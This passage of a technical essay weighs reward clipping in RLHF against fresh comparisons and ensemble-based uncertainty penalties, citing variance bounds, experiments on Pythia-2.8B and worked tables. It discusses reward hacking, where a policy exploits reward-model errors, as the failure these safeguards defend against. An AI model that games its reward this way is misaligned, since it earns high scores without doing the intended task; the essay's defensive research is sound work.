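The effect of clipping depends on how the clipped rewards are distributed across prompts, as well as on their overall share. Suppose 16% of rewards are above the cap. If this is true of every prompt, a group of eight responses almost never ties completely, and the policy can still learn from each group. If instead all the responses to 16% of prompts are above the cap, perhaps because the developer did not centre the rewards, the policy learns nothing from those prompts' rewards. The developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring the share of groups whose clipped rewards have zero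 variance. NVIDIA's code has an option to discard such groups and sample more prompts, and in the second case the developer would need about 19% more prompts to fill the same batch.

### What clipping costs

Razin and colleagues study how training speed depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent responses. Clipping never increases the difference between two rewards, so it never increases the variance.

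Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward for a prompt by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the starting variance, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the bound tenfold. It applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

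The study does not test clipping, but the theorem suggests when clipping would be harmful. Suppose the rewards for each prompt start with a standard deviation of 2 and the cap is again 10.

| Average reward at the start | Share at the cap | Variance remaining | Increase in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 75% | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 84% | 7% | 2.4 times |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 17 times |

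The last two rows could easily occur with uncentred rewards. These figures are increases in a minimum, so actual training could slow down by more or less than they show. GRPO's rescaling would offset some of the loss.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO for six epochs, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on data labelled by ArmoRM, and made one more reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. This reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five weaker models. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. A smooth bound such as the sigmoid could have the same effect, because it also keeps the ranking and shrinks the gaps.

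After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because of the deliberately flattened reward, while the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with it. These figures come from only a few reward functions. Some of the weaker models beat direct training on ArmoRM in the first couple of epochs, but with longer training their true reward levelled off sooner and could decline through reward hacking.

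Whether a clip helps or hurts therefore depends on when it starts giving different responses the same reward. If this happens at the start of training, it slows learning while the reward model is still fairly reliable. The slowdown is useful if it begins only after the policy has reached scores where the reward model is unreliable.

### Fresh comparisons

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses on which people were asked to judge. Tang and colleagues bound the resulting error for rewards between 0 and 1. The average error under the current policy is at most

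√(1 + χ²) · e,

where e is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy's responses from that distribution. With e = 0.05 and χ² = 3, the bound is 0.1. If the policy is 8 nats away from the training distribution, the bound is at least 2.7, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses keeps the first factor small. If a fraction a of the training data comes from the current policy, no response is more than 1/a times as common under the policy as in the data, so the factor is at most 1/√a. This bound is about 1.4 when half the data are new and 3.2 when a tenth are, however far the policy has moved. The reward model must still fit the new data well, and the guarantee weakens as the policy changes further.

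The five reward models in the study by Razin and colleagues differ in how many of their comparisons came from the initial policy. The table shows four of the models.

| Comparisons from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

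Taking half the comparisons from the policy gave most of the improvement on its own responses, with almost no loss elsewhere. It also raised the variance, so fresh comparisons, unlike a clip, can speed up learning. They cost far more than clipping because people have to judge new responses, although in this experiment the judgements came from ArmoRM.

In Oko and colleagues' bound on distortion, B measures the mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. Collecting fresh comparisons can increase B if the reference stays fixed while the policy being sampled has moved away from it. The developer can reset the reference to the current policy at the same time, which brings B back towards zero. Hugging Face's RLOO trainer has an option, off by default, that mixes the current policy into the reference every 512 steps. But the KL penalty then only keeps the policy close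 to a moving reference, so the policy can drift much further from the original model.

### Uncertainty-aware rewards

Instead of capping all high rewards, a developer can lower the rewards about which the reward model is unsure. The usual way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers the common ways of combining their scores:

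r_eff(y) = −λ · ln(average of exp(−r/λ)),

where the average is over the reward models' scores for y. The formula comes from supposing that an opponent can shift weight towards the lower scores, at a price of λ per nat of divergence. As λ becomes large, the result approaches the mean score. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

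Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a score of 9 and the other two give it 1.

| λ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | −106 |

For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as the default, because the shape of a distribution beyond its variance is hard to estimate from a few scores. At penalty weights as small as those Fu and colleagues use, the approximation can be far too pessimistic, as in the last row. Hahami and colleagues note that it can fall below every score in the ensemble. They also allow the weight on uncertainty to differ from the KL penalty weight, which would avoid the problem but add another number to tune. Their paper reports no experiments.

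The evidence for ensembles comes from earlier work. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that pessimistic combinations of reward models' scores reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reportedly reached similar conclusions but noted that the models in an ensemble can fail in the same way. Using the lowest score could also do worse than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

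An ensemble can catch errors that lie inside any reasonable clipping interval if its members disagree about them. It does not address distortion, because with unlimited comparisons all the members would learn the same pooled reward, and the ensemble would not reveal disagreement between users.

### Where a clip is the cheapest safeguard

A clip is most useful against rare, very large errors that nobody anticipated. If all ten models in an ensemble give a worthless response a reward of 100, taking the lowest score still gives 100, while a cap at 5 removes most of the error. New comparisons would correct the error only after the policy had produced the response often enough for people to judge it. Limiting the chi-squared divergence would help, but it would also hold back rare good responses. A clip needs no extra labels or models, and a wide clip on centred rewards changes nothing until a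 reward falls outside its range.

Clipping is especially useful with RLOO or PPO on raw rewards, where one faulty score can dominate an update. It is also a sensible precaution when a developer adds a new reward model whose range is unknown, or when rewards might have heavy tails. There is less reason to clip with GRPO, and no need to with a sound pass-or-fail check, which produces no extreme rewards.

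Even if the training logs show that no reward was clipped, that does not mean a theorem about clipped rewards also holds for raw ones. Oko and colleagues' bound concerns the optimal policy, which depends on the rewards of all possible responses, including those not yet sampled in training. If none of 10,000 sampled responses has a reward outside the clipping interval, the probability of such a reward could still be about 0.03%, and the KL examples show how much a policy can gain from far rarer responses.

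Clipping does not protect against errors inside the interval. If a common kind of bad response has a reward of 4 and the cap is 5, the policy has the same incentive to produce it with or without the clip. The developer then needs a more accurate reward, for instance one trained on comparisons that include such responses.
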